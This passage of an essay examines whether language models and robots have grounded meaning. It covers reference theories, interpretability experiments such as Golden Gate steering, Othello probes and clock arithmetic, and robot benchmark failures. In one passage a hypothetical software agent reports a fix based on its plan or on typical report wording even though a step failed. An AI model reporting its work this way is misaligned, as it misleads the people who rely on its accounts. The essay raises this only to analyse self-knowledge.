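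Mitchell's distinction matters because few people now use a bare language model. An assistant that looks up a veterinary website before answering the question about grapes does more than continue text. But we can't tell from this distinction whether the model inside the assistant has a state that is about dogs. That depends on what gives a state its meaning, and philosophers had several theories about this long before language models existed.

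### Where a word came from

The philosopher Hilary Putnam admitted he could not tell an elm from a beech. But when he said "elm" he was talking about elms, because he had learned the word in a community where some people could tell the difference. On this kind of theory, a word refers to something because of a chain of causes and uses that leads back to it. The speaker need not know much about the thing or have ever seen it.

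Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen (2024) apply this idea to language models. The words in a model's training text have a history that connects them to things in the world. People wrote "dog" after meeting dogs, or after learning the word from people who had. The model may therefore refer to dogs when it uses the word, just as Putnam referred to elms. If so, the octopus is less cut off from the world than it seemed, since it picked up "coconut" from people who were looking at coconuts.

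Repeating a word is not always using it, though. A photocopier that reproduces "elm" doesn't refer to anything. The philosopher Saul Kripke, who developed this kind of theory for names, gave the example of someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark. The name's history leads back to the emperor, but it now refers to the aardvark. Kripke concluded that a speaker must intend to use a name as the people who passed it on did. Training does keep a model's use of "dog" close to people's use, but whether anything in a model amounts to an intention is much less certain. Until that is settled, the theory doesn't establish that a model refers to elms, as Putnam did, rather than only reproducing the word, as a photocopier does.

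The relevant history of the robot dog's "owner near" state starts when the owner stored her face, so the state is about her, even if her twin sister can also trigger it. If a shop assistant had tested the robot and left his own face in its memory, the causal history would lead to him, although the label would still read "owner near". The label therefore can't settle what the state is about. The example also shows a limit of the theory, since no community uses the state as people use a word, and others created the entire history that fixes what the state is about.

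### What a state is for

Other philosophers explain meaning by function. A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise, but its function is to pump blood, because hearts survived through evolution by pumping blood and keeping animals alive. Similarly, some brain cells have the function of detecting edges in what we see, because evolution favoured them for responding to edges. If one fires when there is no edge, it has failed to perform its function, and this failure counts as an error. The theory's main attraction is that it explains how a state can be wrong about something, which would be impossible if the state merely occurred whenever its cause did.

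On this basis, the published version of Coelho Mollo and Millière's *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026) sets two conditions for a state to be about something. The state must carry information about something in the world, perhaps through a long chain of intermediaries, and evolution, learning or training must have selected it because it carried that information.

Engineers wrote the robot dog's face-matching program to track its owner. That gives the state a function, but only in the way that a fuel gauge has one, and its meaning seems borrowed from the engineers. A robot could instead start with random connections and strengthen whichever ones lead to it being stroked. Suppose it develops a state that comes on when its owner approaches, and that this state persists because it tracks her. If a life-size photograph of her sets it off, the robot has made an error by a standard that nobody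 wrote down, although somebody did choose strokes as the reward.

A language model's initial training seems to give its internal states the function of predicting the next token, which concerns only text. Coelho Mollo and Millière think later training changes this. When developers reward a model for factual accuracy, the answer "No, grapes can poison dogs" earns a reward because grapes can poison dogs. Training strengthens certain internal states because they help the model get such answers right, so those states acquire the function of carrying information about dogs. The model need not be reliable for this to happen, just as a rabbit's alarm is about predators even if the rabbit flees from a hundred harmless shadows for every fox.

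They argue more cautiously that predicting text may sometimes be enough. There are vastly more possible descriptions than situations, so a model can save a great deal of capacity by tracking the situation and working out the wording instead of memorising the descriptions. Where a subject has strict rules, as a board game does, training could select for internal states that track the game.

Coelho Mollo and Millière's claim is about reference, not understanding. Cells that represent edges do not understand edges. SayCan, an earlier system, used a language model to break spoken instructions into steps for a robot, but the model learned nothing from the robot's successes and failures. On their view, having a body therefore added nothing to what the model's words referred to. In a 2026 blog post on their paper, they contrast this with newer systems such as Google's Gemini Robotics, whose training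 combines images, language and movement. Training keeps some of these systems' internal states because they help the robot act successfully.

After skimming an early version of the paper, Harnad objected that it had missed the difference between direct and indirect grounding. He said he didn't really know what "intrinsic meaning" was. He wanted to know whether words mean something *to* the system that produces them. He held that for this, the system must be able to recognise and handle the things that a minimal set of its words refers to. He thought a robot that could do this as well as a person, over a lifetime, might mean what it said. He was also unimpressed by the change from symbols to vectors, because numbers are symbols too.

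Coelho Mollo and Millière object to Harnad that connecting a word to a sensory image only connects one inner state to another. They imagine a model trained on complete recordings of what people see, hear, feel and do. It would connect the word "dog" to countless sights and sounds, but it would still only be predicting recordings. The objection works well against the idea that images are enough to make a word about something, but less well against Harnad's requirement, which includes abilities that involve real objects, such as picking up an apple.

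The two views differ on a robot assembled by chance with every ability of a trained one. By Harnad's test its words would be grounded, but by Coelho Mollo and Millière's they would not, because nothing had selected its states. Conversely, people who lose their sight and the use of their limbs can no longer recognise or handle a dog, yet their word "dog" hasn't lost its meaning. The natural explanation is that they once could, so Harnad's view seems to need some history as well.

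A more damaging objection concerns what the training selected for, even granting that selection matters. *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, a 2026 conference paper, argues that a model's states at first represent which words occur together, and that later training redirects them towards what people believe. Cojocariu, in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, similarly objects that the link to the world belongs to the human raters and the model only borrows it. For example, many people believe dogs see in black and white, but dogs see blues and yellows. If the raters share that belief, training will reward the false answer.

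Coelho Mollo and Millière can reply that a pupil who learns this mistake from a teacher still has a mistaken belief about dogs. But the pupil's belief is about dogs for other reasons, while the model's state was supposed to be about dogs because training rewarded accuracy. When opinion differed from fact, training rewarded agreement with opinion. The objection is much weaker when the reward depends on a result, such as whether a robot's gripper lifted the cup. The theory of function therefore makes a better case for robots trained on such results than for chatbots trained on approval.

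Wojciech Kryszak, commenting on the blog post, asked how a language model differs from an ordinary industrial controller, whose internal states engineers also choose because they guide successful behaviour. Part of the answer may be that the difference is smaller than people expect. Coelho Mollo and Millière require little for a state to be about something, and they deny that it requires a mind.

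### A word's place among other words

A different tradition explains meaning by the connections between concepts. Knowing what "dog" means involves knowing that a dog is an animal, that a puppy is a young dog, and that something that barks is probably a dog. Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill argued in 2022 that language models capture important parts of meaning because the relations among their internal states reflect many of the relations among our concepts. This view easily accounts for words like "unicorn", which have meaning even though there are no unicorns to cause people to use them.

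On this theory, the vector for "dog" has a rich meaning and the robot's "owner near" state has almost none. The state is connected only to the face-matching program and the tail. If the owner had stored the postman's face instead, those connections would be the same, so nothing about the state's role makes it about an owner.

The same difficulty affects the model on a larger scale. A distant planet might have animals that look and behave just like dogs but share no ancestor with them. The people there might have a word for these animals that is connected to their words for barking and puppies just as "dog" is connected to ours. Their word would still refer to their animals and not to dogs, so the same network of concepts can describe different things. Piantadosi and Hill can accept this and say that reference is only one part of meaning, and that a model might have other parts without it.

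*A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (Floridi, Jia and Tohmé, 2025) objects that human concepts get their roles partly from the senses and social life, and that a model's patterns are only "shadows" of meaningful language. A person's concept of a dog is connected with the smell of wet fur and perhaps with the memory of a bite, while the model has only the words for these. Its concept of a dog, if it has one, is therefore missing some connections. The connections it does have could still matter, unless only sensory ones do.

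### Use in a shared practice

Ludwig Wittgenstein thought that in most cases the meaning of a word is its use in the language. He described a builder who calls out "slab" and an assistant who brings one. Understanding the word here means being able to take part in the work, where one can bring the right thing or the wrong thing. On this view, looking for an object or inner image that the word stands for misses how the word functions.

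Nobody uses the robot dog's "owner near" state, since it is hidden inside the machine, but people can use its wag. Suppose a family comes to treat the wag as a sign that the dog's owner is home, and adjusts the robot when it wags at the postman. The wag now has a use in the household, and it can be wrong. The same is true of a doorbell, which can malfunction and ring when nobody is there, so a signal's having a use in a practice doesn't mean that the device producing it takes part in that practice.

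A language model's use of "dog" looks more like the use of "slab" by the builder's assistant in Wittgenstein's example, because people ask the model about dogs, rely on its answers and correct them. Reto Gubelmann (2024) argues that feedback during training draws models into practices governed by norms, so their words have meaning in Wittgenstein's sense. Floridi, Jia and Tohmé reply that people use models within these practices but the models don't take part. Their argument draws on Robert Brandom, for whom making a claim means committing oneself to it, giving reasons when asked, and being responsible for it. A reward signal changes a model's weights, but the model does not accept or reject it as a reason.

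The law has so far held companies, not their AI systems, responsible for what the systems say. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada liable after its chatbot told a customer about a refund policy that did not exist. *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots* argues that responsibility is a matter of a system's status, which society decides, and not its competence. That seems right as far as it goes. But if Brandom is correct, status is part of what it takes to mean something, and a highly competent system could still lack that status. A model can already give reasons and withdraw a claim when shown contrary evidence. Whether it could also answer for the claim depends partly on whether it has anything at stake.

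### Going round the problem

Floridi, Jia and Tohmé conclude that language models do not solve the symbol grounding problem but circumvent it. They compare two routes from a question to an answer. In the human route, a person in a situation *h* consults reliable sources and draws some conclusions, which form a set *P*<sub>human</sub>(*h*). In the other route, the person types a prompt, the model turns it into tokens and produces more tokens, and the person reads these as a set of claims, *P*<sub>AI</sub>(*h*). The model's answer is sound when every claim in it belongs to the human set:

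*P*<sub>AI</sub>(*h*) ⊆ *P*<sub>human</sub>(*h*)

Suppose good sources say that grapes can poison dogs, and a model says this but adds that peeled grapes are safe. The answer fails Floridi, Jia and Tohmé's test because the extra claim is not in the sources, and they call this a hallucination. Their test compares the model with the sources and not directly with the world, so if the sources are all mistaken, a model can pass by repeating the mistake.

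The human route also includes experience, which the model's route lacks. People can look at a dog, while the model works only with text that people have already connected to dogs. A person then has to interpret its output, so the model's success depends on grounding done by others. Floridi, Jia and Tohmé add that this makes hallucinations unavoidable, because a model cannot check the world to tell a likely sentence from a true one.

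Floridi, Jia and Tohmé extend the argument to robots and models with cameras, which they say process digital representations of the world without experiencing it. This step is weaker, because our eyes also turn light into signals, and our brains have only those signals to work with. If that cuts a robot off from the world, it should cut us off too. They rely on human perception being experience and not just processing, so their argument about robots is about consciousness. They accept that philosophers still disagree about whether a sufficiently sophisticated robot could ground its own symbols.

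Coelho Mollo and Millière give the best reply to the argument about text. They argue that depending on other people explains *how* a system came to have meaning, while the grounding problem is about *whether* it has any. Most of us have never been near enriched uranium. We learned about it from people who learned about it from others, and our thoughts are still about uranium. Someone who inherits a house owns it, which is a problem for Floridi, Jia and Tohmé's claim about the model's relation to human language that "inheritance is not possession".

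Harnad would say that we understand talk of uranium because we have handled metal and felt heat, while a text-only model has no experience of its own and relies entirely on what it inherits from human text. Coelho Mollo and Millière acknowledge that this complete dependence makes the model substantially different from people. That is a good reason to doubt that the model understands uranium as we do, but a weaker reason to deny that its word refers to uranium, since any one of our own words can refer to something we have never experienced.

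Taddeo and Floridi's rule against outside help suits one version of the problem well, the question of how meaning began. The first speakers had nobody to learn meanings from, so an explanation of how meaning began can't assume that somebody already had it. Children and language models come later and can get meanings from others. A rule that excluded those meanings would exclude most of what any of us can talk about. A model could have a word that is about dogs even if it avoided the problem of how meaning began.

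Suppose every person died tonight but a language model kept running, and tomorrow it printed a sentence containing the words "dogs" and "grapes". If Floridi, Jia and Tohmé are right, the sentence would mean nothing, because nobody would be left to interpret it. It would still be about dogs and grapes if Coelho Mollo and Millière are right, because the model's past training is what makes it about them.

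## What experiments find inside language models

If a language model has internal states that are about dogs, those states should respond to dogs in the text and affect what the model writes. Researchers in the field of mechanistic interpretability look for such states. They have an advantage over neuroscientists because they can record every number in a running model, change any of them, and run the same input again.

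### Reading a feature and changing it

A *feature* is a property of the input that a model has learned to detect, such as whether a text mentions a dog. Many researchers think that models store most features as directions in the space of their vectors. To look for the dog feature, a researcher runs the model on thousands of texts, some that mention dogs and some that don't, and saves one layer's vector for each text. The researcher then trains a small separate program, called a *probe*, to tell the two groups of vectors apart.

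The simplest kind of probe multiplies each number in the vector *x* by a learned weight, adds up the results, and adds a constant *b*:

score = *w* · *x* + *b*

A positive score means that the feature is present. Real vectors contain hundreds or thousands of numbers, but two are enough for an example. If *w* = (1, −2) and *b* = 0, the vector (3, 1) scores 3 − 2 = 1, so the probe detects a dog.

An accurate probe is weak evidence on its own. If all the texts without dogs were about furniture, the probe may have learned to detect animals rather than dogs. A powerful probe may also work out the answer itself from information that the model merely passed along. And the model may never use what the probe finds, just as the robot dog's program never uses its battery log. Beckmann and Queloz discuss a climate simulation that has no variable for jet streams. An expert could still locate the jet streams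 from the simulation's numbers, but few people would say that the simulation understands them.

The researcher tests whether the model uses a feature by changing that feature. Subtracting 0.4 × (1, −2) from (3, 1) gives (2.6, 1.8), which scores −1, so the probe now classifies the vector as "no dog". The researcher puts the altered vector back into the model, lets the model finish, and checks whether the output changes as predicted. If the model still writes about the dog as before, the probe has probably found something that the model doesn't depend on.

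### Concepts

Beckmann and Queloz's first grade of understanding requires a model to connect the different appearances of one thing. Their main example comes from a 2024 study of Claude 3 Sonnet by Adly Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic, which makes the model.

A model packs more features into a layer than the layer has neurons, so each neuron takes part in many features and is hard to interpret. Templeton's team trained a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to represent the layer's activity using far more units, and penalised it unless most of them stayed close to zero. Each active unit then tends to match a single feature, so the team did not have to choose a feature in advance and train a probe for it. The method is still controversial because it sometimes splits one concept across several units or picks up statistical artefacts.

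One unit in Claude became active when the input named the Golden Gate Bridge, described it, mentioned it in another language or showed a picture of it. The unit reached its highest values only for that bridge, so it was not a general bridge detector. Researchers then fixed the unit at ten times its normal maximum and asked the model about its physical form. Claude normally answers that it doesn't have one, but this time it replied that it was the Golden Gate Bridge and described its orange colour and cables.

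A model's claim to be a bridge is weak evidence that it understands, but the experiment shows that the feature can control what the model writes. It shows less about how much the feature contributes at its ordinary strength, because the experiment set it to ten times its maximum, far outside the model's normal range.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, made a subtler change to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in 2024. They asked it for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Of the 27 features they had identified as multilingual, 20 were active in all three languages. They then suppressed the features for "opposite" and turned on features for "synonym" that they had found using an English prompt. The model produced a synonym of "small" in whichever language the question used. If the model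 answered in French only by looking up stored French phrases, a change taken from an English prompt would not have this effect.

English seemed to be the default output language, so these concepts were not perfectly neutral between languages. The synonym features also had to be six times as active as in the English prompt they came from.

### From Dallas to Austin

The next grade of understanding concerns how a model links facts about the world. Lindsey and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Haiku complete a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, and it correctly supplied "Austin". It could have got there in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas to Austin, or it could have memorised a similar sentence.

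To find out, they built a replacement for part of the model out of 30 million features that are easier to interpret. They traced which features made which others more active and grouped related ones by hand. The resulting diagram had a path from "Dallas" to "Texas", and another from "Texas" and "capital" together to "Austin". Since the diagram described the replacement, they tested its predictions on the original model.

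When researchers suppressed the "Dallas" features, the "Texas" features became less active, and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features for naming a capital, it completed the sentence with something other than a capital. They then replaced the Texas features with California features taken from a prompt about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento", even though its prompt was still about Dallas.

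A memorised sentence about Dallas could not have produced Sacramento, so an internal state representing Texas was guiding the answer. The diagram also contained a direct route from "Dallas" to "Austin", so the model was using a shortcut at the same time. The researchers estimate that their method gives satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and this example is one of those.

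### Tracking a board from its moves

The facts about Dallas stay the same while the model reads, but a game of Othello is harder to track because each move can change many facts at once. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on a 64-square board. A new disc must trap a line of the opponent's discs between itself and another disc of the same colour, and the trapped discs then change colour. A list of moves doesn't directly show who holds a square, because a disc may have changed colour several times since it was placed.

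In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model on the moves of 20 million randomly generated games of Othello. Each move was one of 60 tokens, and the model received neither the rules nor a picture of the board. When continuing games it had not seen, it made illegal moves 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 93 per cent before training. The researchers trained another version after removing every game that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves. When tested on games with that opening, it made illegal moves 0.02 per cent of the time, so it can't have been relying on memorised games.

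Researchers then trained probes to read the state of each square from the model's activity. The best probes had an error rate of 1.7 per cent, compared with 26 per cent for the same kind of probe on an untrained network, so the lower error rate depended on what the model had learned.

The researchers then altered the model's activity until the probe's output indicated a different disc on one square, and compared the model's next moves with the legal moves on the altered board. Over 1,000 positions, the model made an average of 0.12 mistakes, compared with 2.68 if its moves had still matched the original board. In another 1,000 positions that could never occur in a legal game, and so could not have appeared in training, the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06.

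These probes were small neural networks. Simpler linear probes got at least 20 per cent of squares wrong, which suggested that the model stored the board in a complicated form. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) found that the model records whether a disc belongs to the player whose turn it is or to the opponent, rather than whether it is black or white. With those labels, linear probes worked almost perfectly, and adding or subtracting a vector was enough to control the model's moves.

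Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, repeated the experiment with seven language models, including Mistral, LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, and found that the models learned similar features of the board.

The Othello model, like Bender and Koller's octopus, had only a stream of signals to learn from, and it recovered much of the structure of the system that produced them. This is evidence against the idea that such a learner can pick up only which signals tend to follow which. It doesn't settle what the signals refer to, because nothing in the training data distinguished a wooden board from any other system in which 64 things change by the same rules.

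### A rule for adding on a clock

A model needs a general procedure instead of memorised facts to reach Beckmann and Queloz's highest grade of understanding. The best-studied case is addition on a clock face, where the numbers start again from zero after a full turn, so 9 + 5 = 2 on a 12-hour clock.

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers on a clock with 113 hours, where 55 + 71 = 13. They trained it on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible sums and kept the rest for testing. The network soon got every training sum right but did badly on the others, as one would expect if it had memorised the answers. After about 10,000 passes through the training sums, it began to get nearly all the others right too. Researchers call this delayed improvement "grokking".

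The rule that the network learned is easier to follow on a 12-hour clock. Each hour is 30 degrees, so 9 is at 270 degrees and 5 is at 150. Adding them gives 420 degrees, which is a full turn plus 60 degrees, or 2 o'clock. Because a full turn returns to the same point, adding the angles gives the remainder after division by 12 with no need to divide.

The network stores the cosine and sine of each angle and combines them with a formula from school trigonometry:

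cos(*x* + *y*) = cos *x* cos *y* − sin *x* sin *y*

For 270 and 150 degrees, this gives 0 × (−0.87) − (−1) × 0.5 = 0.5, which is the cosine of 60 degrees.

To choose an answer, the network then scores each candidate by the cosine of the angle between it and the sum. The right answer, 2, scores 1, but its neighbours, 1 and 3, each score 0.87, which is too close to separate them reliably. So the network runs several clocks at different speeds at once. In the table, the second clock turns three times as far per hour as the first, and the third turns five times as far.

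| Candidate answer | Speed 1 | Speed 3 | Speed 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 1 or 3 | 0.87 | 0 | −0.87 | 0 |
| 0 or 4 | 0.5 | −1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 11 or 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 or 6 | −0.5 | 1 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 9 or 7 | −0.87 | 0 | 0.87 | 0 |
| 8 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −3 |

The second clock on its own can't tell 2 from 6 or 10, but the other two rule those out. Only the right answer does well on every clock. (The totals are this tidy because 12 is a convenient number.)

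The actual network used five speeds: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. When Nanda and colleagues removed those five from its calculations, its performance fell to chance. Removing the other 95 per cent of possible speeds improved its performance slightly, because this mostly removed leftover memorisation. They also saw the rule forming long before the test scores rose. Training included a penalty on large weights, which gradually cleared away the memorised answers. Without this penalty or something similar, the network never generalised.

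The network received each number as an arbitrary token, so nothing in the input placed 56 next to 55. It had to learn their order from the sums. This is good evidence for understanding in the organisational sense, at least of one small subject. But the case is about as favourable as anyone could design, with a tiny network, a finite set of facts and a single rule that covers them all.

*A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports that an image generator trained on pictures of numbers also adds them using repeating waves. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) notes that earlier researchers got different circuits by changing the training settings, but argues that a single, more abstract algorithm underlies them.

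Multiplication seemed to be an exception, because researchers looked for a few clean waves and found a jumble of all of them. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows that they were using a tool suited to addition. The network first turns multiplication into addition. On a clock with seven hours, for example, starting from 1 and repeatedly multiplying by 3 gives 1, 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 and then 1 again. Multiplying 6 by 4 then means adding their steps along this list. The number 6 is three steps along and 4 is four, and seven steps go once round the list and one step further, to 3. Ordinary multiplication gives the same answer, since 24 is three sevens with 3 left over. As with the Othello board, researchers missed structure that was already there because they were looking for the wrong thing.

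### Colour and movement from text

Text can capture everything that matters about Othello or clock arithmetic, but it's less clear how much it can convey about colour, smell or the feel of throwing a ball.

Text conveys some information about colours and places to models that have never seen a colour or been anywhere. Li and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Mostafa Abdou and others of BERT, an early language model, which found that the geometry of its internal states for colour words was related to a standard three-dimensional map of colours. Beckmann and Queloz mention features for latitude and longitude in Llama-2.

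Qihui Xu and colleagues tested this more broadly in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features of human concepts* (2025), comparing how people and language models rated about 4,400 words. Some scales had little to do with the body, such as how pleasant a word's meaning is. Others covered the senses, such as how much people experience a thing by smell or touch, or movement, such as which parts of the body they use to act on it. The models agreed with people most on the scales unrelated to the body, less on the senses, and least on movement.

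Models also trained on images gave ratings closer to people's on the visual scales, as one would expect if images provide information that text lacks, but training on images was not the only difference between the models. The ratings also show only how a model behaves. A model could give the human answer because many people have written about the smell of coffee, or a different one because it interprets the scale differently.

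People who have been blind from birth, like language models, learn about colour from what others say. In *Shared understanding of color among sighted and blind adults* (2021), Judy Kim, Marina Bedny and colleagues found that blind adults were less likely than sighted ones to say that bananas are yellow. But both groups thought that two bananas, or two stop signs, were more likely to match in colour than two cars, and they gave similar reasons. The blind participants had learned from language why things have the colours they do more reliably than they had learned which colours those are.

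So a person can understand a good deal about a property without ever perceiving it. This supports the idea that text can teach a model something real about colour, but the support is limited because the blind participants also had the other senses that Harnad stressed.

### Good directions from a bad map

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, found that a transformer can predict well without a good internal model of what it predicts, contrary to what the Othello model's success suggests. They trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions based on taxi rides in Manhattan, which has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets in their data. The transformers learned to find routes between two intersections, and usually found the shortest one. Nearly 100 per cent of the turns they predicted were possible, and their internal states seemed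 to encode the ride's current location.

The researchers used a simple game to explain why this is weaker evidence than it looks. Players drop discs into a grid with seven columns and 1,000 rows until it's full, and a move is legal unless the chosen column is full. A program that stores nothing about the board and chooses columns at random makes a legal move in more than 99 per cent of positions.

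Testing whether a single move is legal often doesn't distinguish two positions. Suppose a column has three free spaces on one board and four on another. Both boards allow three more discs in that column, but only the second allows a fourth. In general, any two different positions allow different sequences of moves, but the difference may appear only in long sequences.

Vafa and colleagues turned this into two tests. If two routes end at the same corner, a model with a coherent map should accept the same onward journeys from both. If they end at different corners, some of the onward journeys it accepts should differ. By these standards, the models were very far from recovering the street map. The maps that the researchers reconstructed from each model's directions contained streets with impossible orientations and flyovers above other streets. The models' route planning also broke down when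 the researchers introduced detours.

Someone who knows Manhattan can usually get round a closed street, even though most people would draw a poor map of their own city. These models did well on ordinary journeys but could not reliably get round closed streets. Their activity seemed to encode the location of the ride although their map as a whole made no sense, so a probe that finds such an encoding does not show that a model has a coherent map.

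Vafa and colleagues report that models of Othello and of logic puzzles can also do well on some tasks while falling far short of capturing the true rules. The interventions on the Othello board still show that the contents of a square affect the next move. A model can use the board to choose one move without meeting the harder requirement of treating every route to the same position alike for the rest of the game.

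### Orbits without gravity

A year later, *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) took its example from the history of astronomy. Johannes Kepler worked out that planets move in ellipses and could predict their positions almost perfectly, but he couldn't say why they moved that way. Isaac Newton's laws explained the ellipses and also answered questions that Kepler's could not, such as how strongly the sun pulls on a planet. The pull is proportional to the planet's mass and to 1/*r*², where *r* is the planet's distance from the sun, so doubling the distance cuts the pull to a quarter.

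Researchers simulated planets orbiting suns and trained a transformer to predict their positions. It predicted orbits accurately, even in solar systems it had not seen. They then trained it a little further, on a small set of examples, to predict the force on the planet at each point. A model that had learned something like Newton's laws should have needed only a few examples to predict the other forces correctly.

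The model's predictions were badly wrong. When the researchers searched for a formula that fit them, they got a law of gravity that made no physical sense, and a different slice of the data produced a different law. They concluded that the model had learned a collection of shortcuts that worked for particular cases.

Their more general method works without any physics. In Othello, for example, different orders of play can lead to the same board. The researchers label every board 0 or 1 at random, train the model on a few labelled games, and look at how it labels others. They repeat this with many random labellings. If the model organises games by their boards, it should give games that reach the same board the same label every time. The Othello models tended instead to group together different boards that allowed the same next moves, which is sensible for a system trained only to name a legal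 move.

The orbit result is strong evidence that a model's correct predictions don't show it has learned the explanation behind them. It doesn't show that the model learned no structure, since an astronomer who knew only Kepler's ellipses would also have failed to supply the forces. Training rewarded only correct positions. In clock arithmetic, the general rule was the simplest way to get the right answers, and the penalty on large weights removed anything more elaborate. With the planets, a set of shortcuts was evidently enough to predict the positions.

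More data may not help. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) reports that gravity did not emerge even with 20 billion tokens of training data, and that the reason is still unclear. These models were also small and each trained on one kind of sequence, as were the Othello and clock models, so neither the failures nor the successes necessarily hold for a large model trained on most of what people have written.

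### Several methods at once

Large models seem to contain both kinds of mechanism, in what Beckmann and Queloz call a "motley mix" of general rules running alongside memorised answers and rough shortcuts. To add 36 and 59, for example, Claude 3.5 Haiku estimates the total at about 92 along one path and works out that it ends in 5 along another, and together they give 95. Even the Othello model appeared to depend less on its internal representation of the board in the last few moves of a game, perhaps because simpler tricks work when few squares are left.

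Researchers have found a circuit in language models that handles the logical form of an argument correctly, whatever the argument is about. But other mechanisms respond to whether the premises sound plausible, and they can override this circuit. A model is then less likely to accept a valid argument about apples if the argument starts from the claim that all plants are institutions.

The parts of a language model used for recall and for reasoning are to some extent separable. Jack Merullo and colleagues identified weights that matter for only a few inputs and removed them. The models became much worse at reciting text and at answering factual questions from memory, but they kept most of their logical reasoning ability.

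A mixture of this kind could help explain why the models that Mancoridis and colleagues tested defined a haiku or a rhyme scheme correctly and then misused it, since one mechanism may produce the definition and another the poem. It also makes it harder to say whether a model understands addition than it was for the clock network. People use shortcuts too, but Beckmann and Queloz think we are better at overriding them and at looking for one explanation that covers many cases. They conclude that a model can contain real understanding and still not deserve the trust we would give a person who had it, because we can't tell from a correct answer which mechanism produced it.

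Looking inside a model could in principle reveal how it produces an answer, but researchers can do this for only some answers. Lindsey and colleagues warned that even their successful cases captured only a small fraction of what the model was doing. They called their method a stepping stone and expected to replace it with significantly different methods. In December 2026, Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that fully explaining a model's mechanisms had proven difficult.

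## Whether a system knows what it is doing

Researchers can trace only part of what happens inside a model, so it would help if an AI system could say what it was doing and why. People can usually do this. Someone filling a kettle can say they are making tea without looking at their hands to find out.

The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe made people's knowledge of what they are doing central to her book *Intention* (1957). She held that people act intentionally when we can ask them "Why?" and expect a reason, such as "to have some tea". A person filling a kettle to make tea can also be described as moving an arm, adding to the water bill and perhaps waking the baby. If they didn't know they were waking the baby, they weren't doing that intentionally, and it makes no sense to ask for their reason. But they do know, without observing themselves, that they are making tea.

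Anscombe imagined a man shopping from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If the list says butter and the man picks up margarine, the mistake is in what he did, and changing the list won't correct it. If the detective writes "butter" when the man picked up margarine, the mistake is in the record. Anscombe thought that our knowledge of our own intentional actions is like the list, because it guides the action, while the detective's record only follows it.

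Her claim may be too strong. The philosopher Donald Davidson pointed out that someone pressing hard on a pen to make ten carbon copies may not know whether the tenth is coming out, but if it is, they are making it intentionally. Still, this person knows what they are trying to do, and we can ask whether a machine knows even that.

### Four machines

A thermostat has nothing that guides it the way a shopping list guides a shopper. Its switch closes when the room gets cold, and only the owner can say why the heating came on.

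A robot dog's program sends a command to wag before the tail moves, so the robot has a record of the movement that doesn't come from sensing the tail. If the tail jams, the error is in the movement and not in the command, just as the error is in the purchase and not in the list when Anscombe's shopper buys margarine instead of butter. In this limited way, even a simple robot resembles Anscombe's agent, although nothing in its program describes the wag as a greeting.

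Better sensors would not supply that description. Freestone argues in *Semantics in robotics* that what things mean to people depends on habits that are not in the data a robot gathers from its surroundings. An ornamental mug can look like any other mug, and only someone who knows the household can tell that nobody drinks from it. People can't tell by looking either, so this limitation is not specific to robots. A robot could learn such habits by watching people, or its makers could supply that information.

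A robot steered by a language model already has much of this information. It can say that it is bringing a cup because somebody wants tea, but those words might not affect what its arm does.

A software agent comes closest to having a shopping list. Suppose someone asks it to fix a program that gets customers' bills wrong. The agent writes a plan, changes the code, runs some tests and reports that it has corrected a rounding error. Its plan works like the shopping list if it controls what the agent does next. The report is harder to classify because the agent could produce it in different ways. It might base the report on the plan, even if one of the steps failed, or on the log of what happened, as the detective would. Or it might write what such reports usually contain. The log is probably the most reliable basis, but an agent that needs the log is finding out what it did by observation.

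This suggests two tests. If we change a system's instructions, its actions should change to match. And if we change what led to an action, the system should give a different reason for it. Researchers have run the first kind of test on robots and the second on language models.

### Robots that fetch the wrong thing

Many recent robots run on vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written command into movements. Roboticists call a trained model of this kind a policy. A common test is LIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks such as putting a bottle of salad dressing in a basket. The best policies succeed more than 95 per cent of the time.

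*LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) pointed out that the LIBERO benchmark tests robot policies on the tasks they trained on, with the objects moved too slightly for a person to notice. When the researchers moved the objects further or changed the task, success rates fell from above 90 per cent to or near zero, although a policy called π0.5 still succeeded 38 per cent of the time on one group of tasks with moved objects. In a task that involved fetching salad dressing, the robot arm picked up alphabet soup when they put it in place of the dressing. It still made the grasping motion when they took the dressing away, and still fetched the dressing when they changed the command to "xxx".

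If a robot arm fetches the dressing whatever the command says, then "because you asked me to" is the wrong explanation for its action, even when someone did ask for the dressing.

*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten policies under seven kinds of change. The table shows the success rates, in per cent, of four of the policies under three of these changes.

| Policy | No change | Camera moved | Arm starts in a new position | Command reworded |
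|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 76.5 | 1.1 | 4.1 | 26.8 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 59.7 | 37.2 | 81.5 |
| π0 | 94.2 | 15.8 | 6.6 | 61.0 |
| UniVLA | 95.2 | 4.3 | 50.3 | 71.8 |

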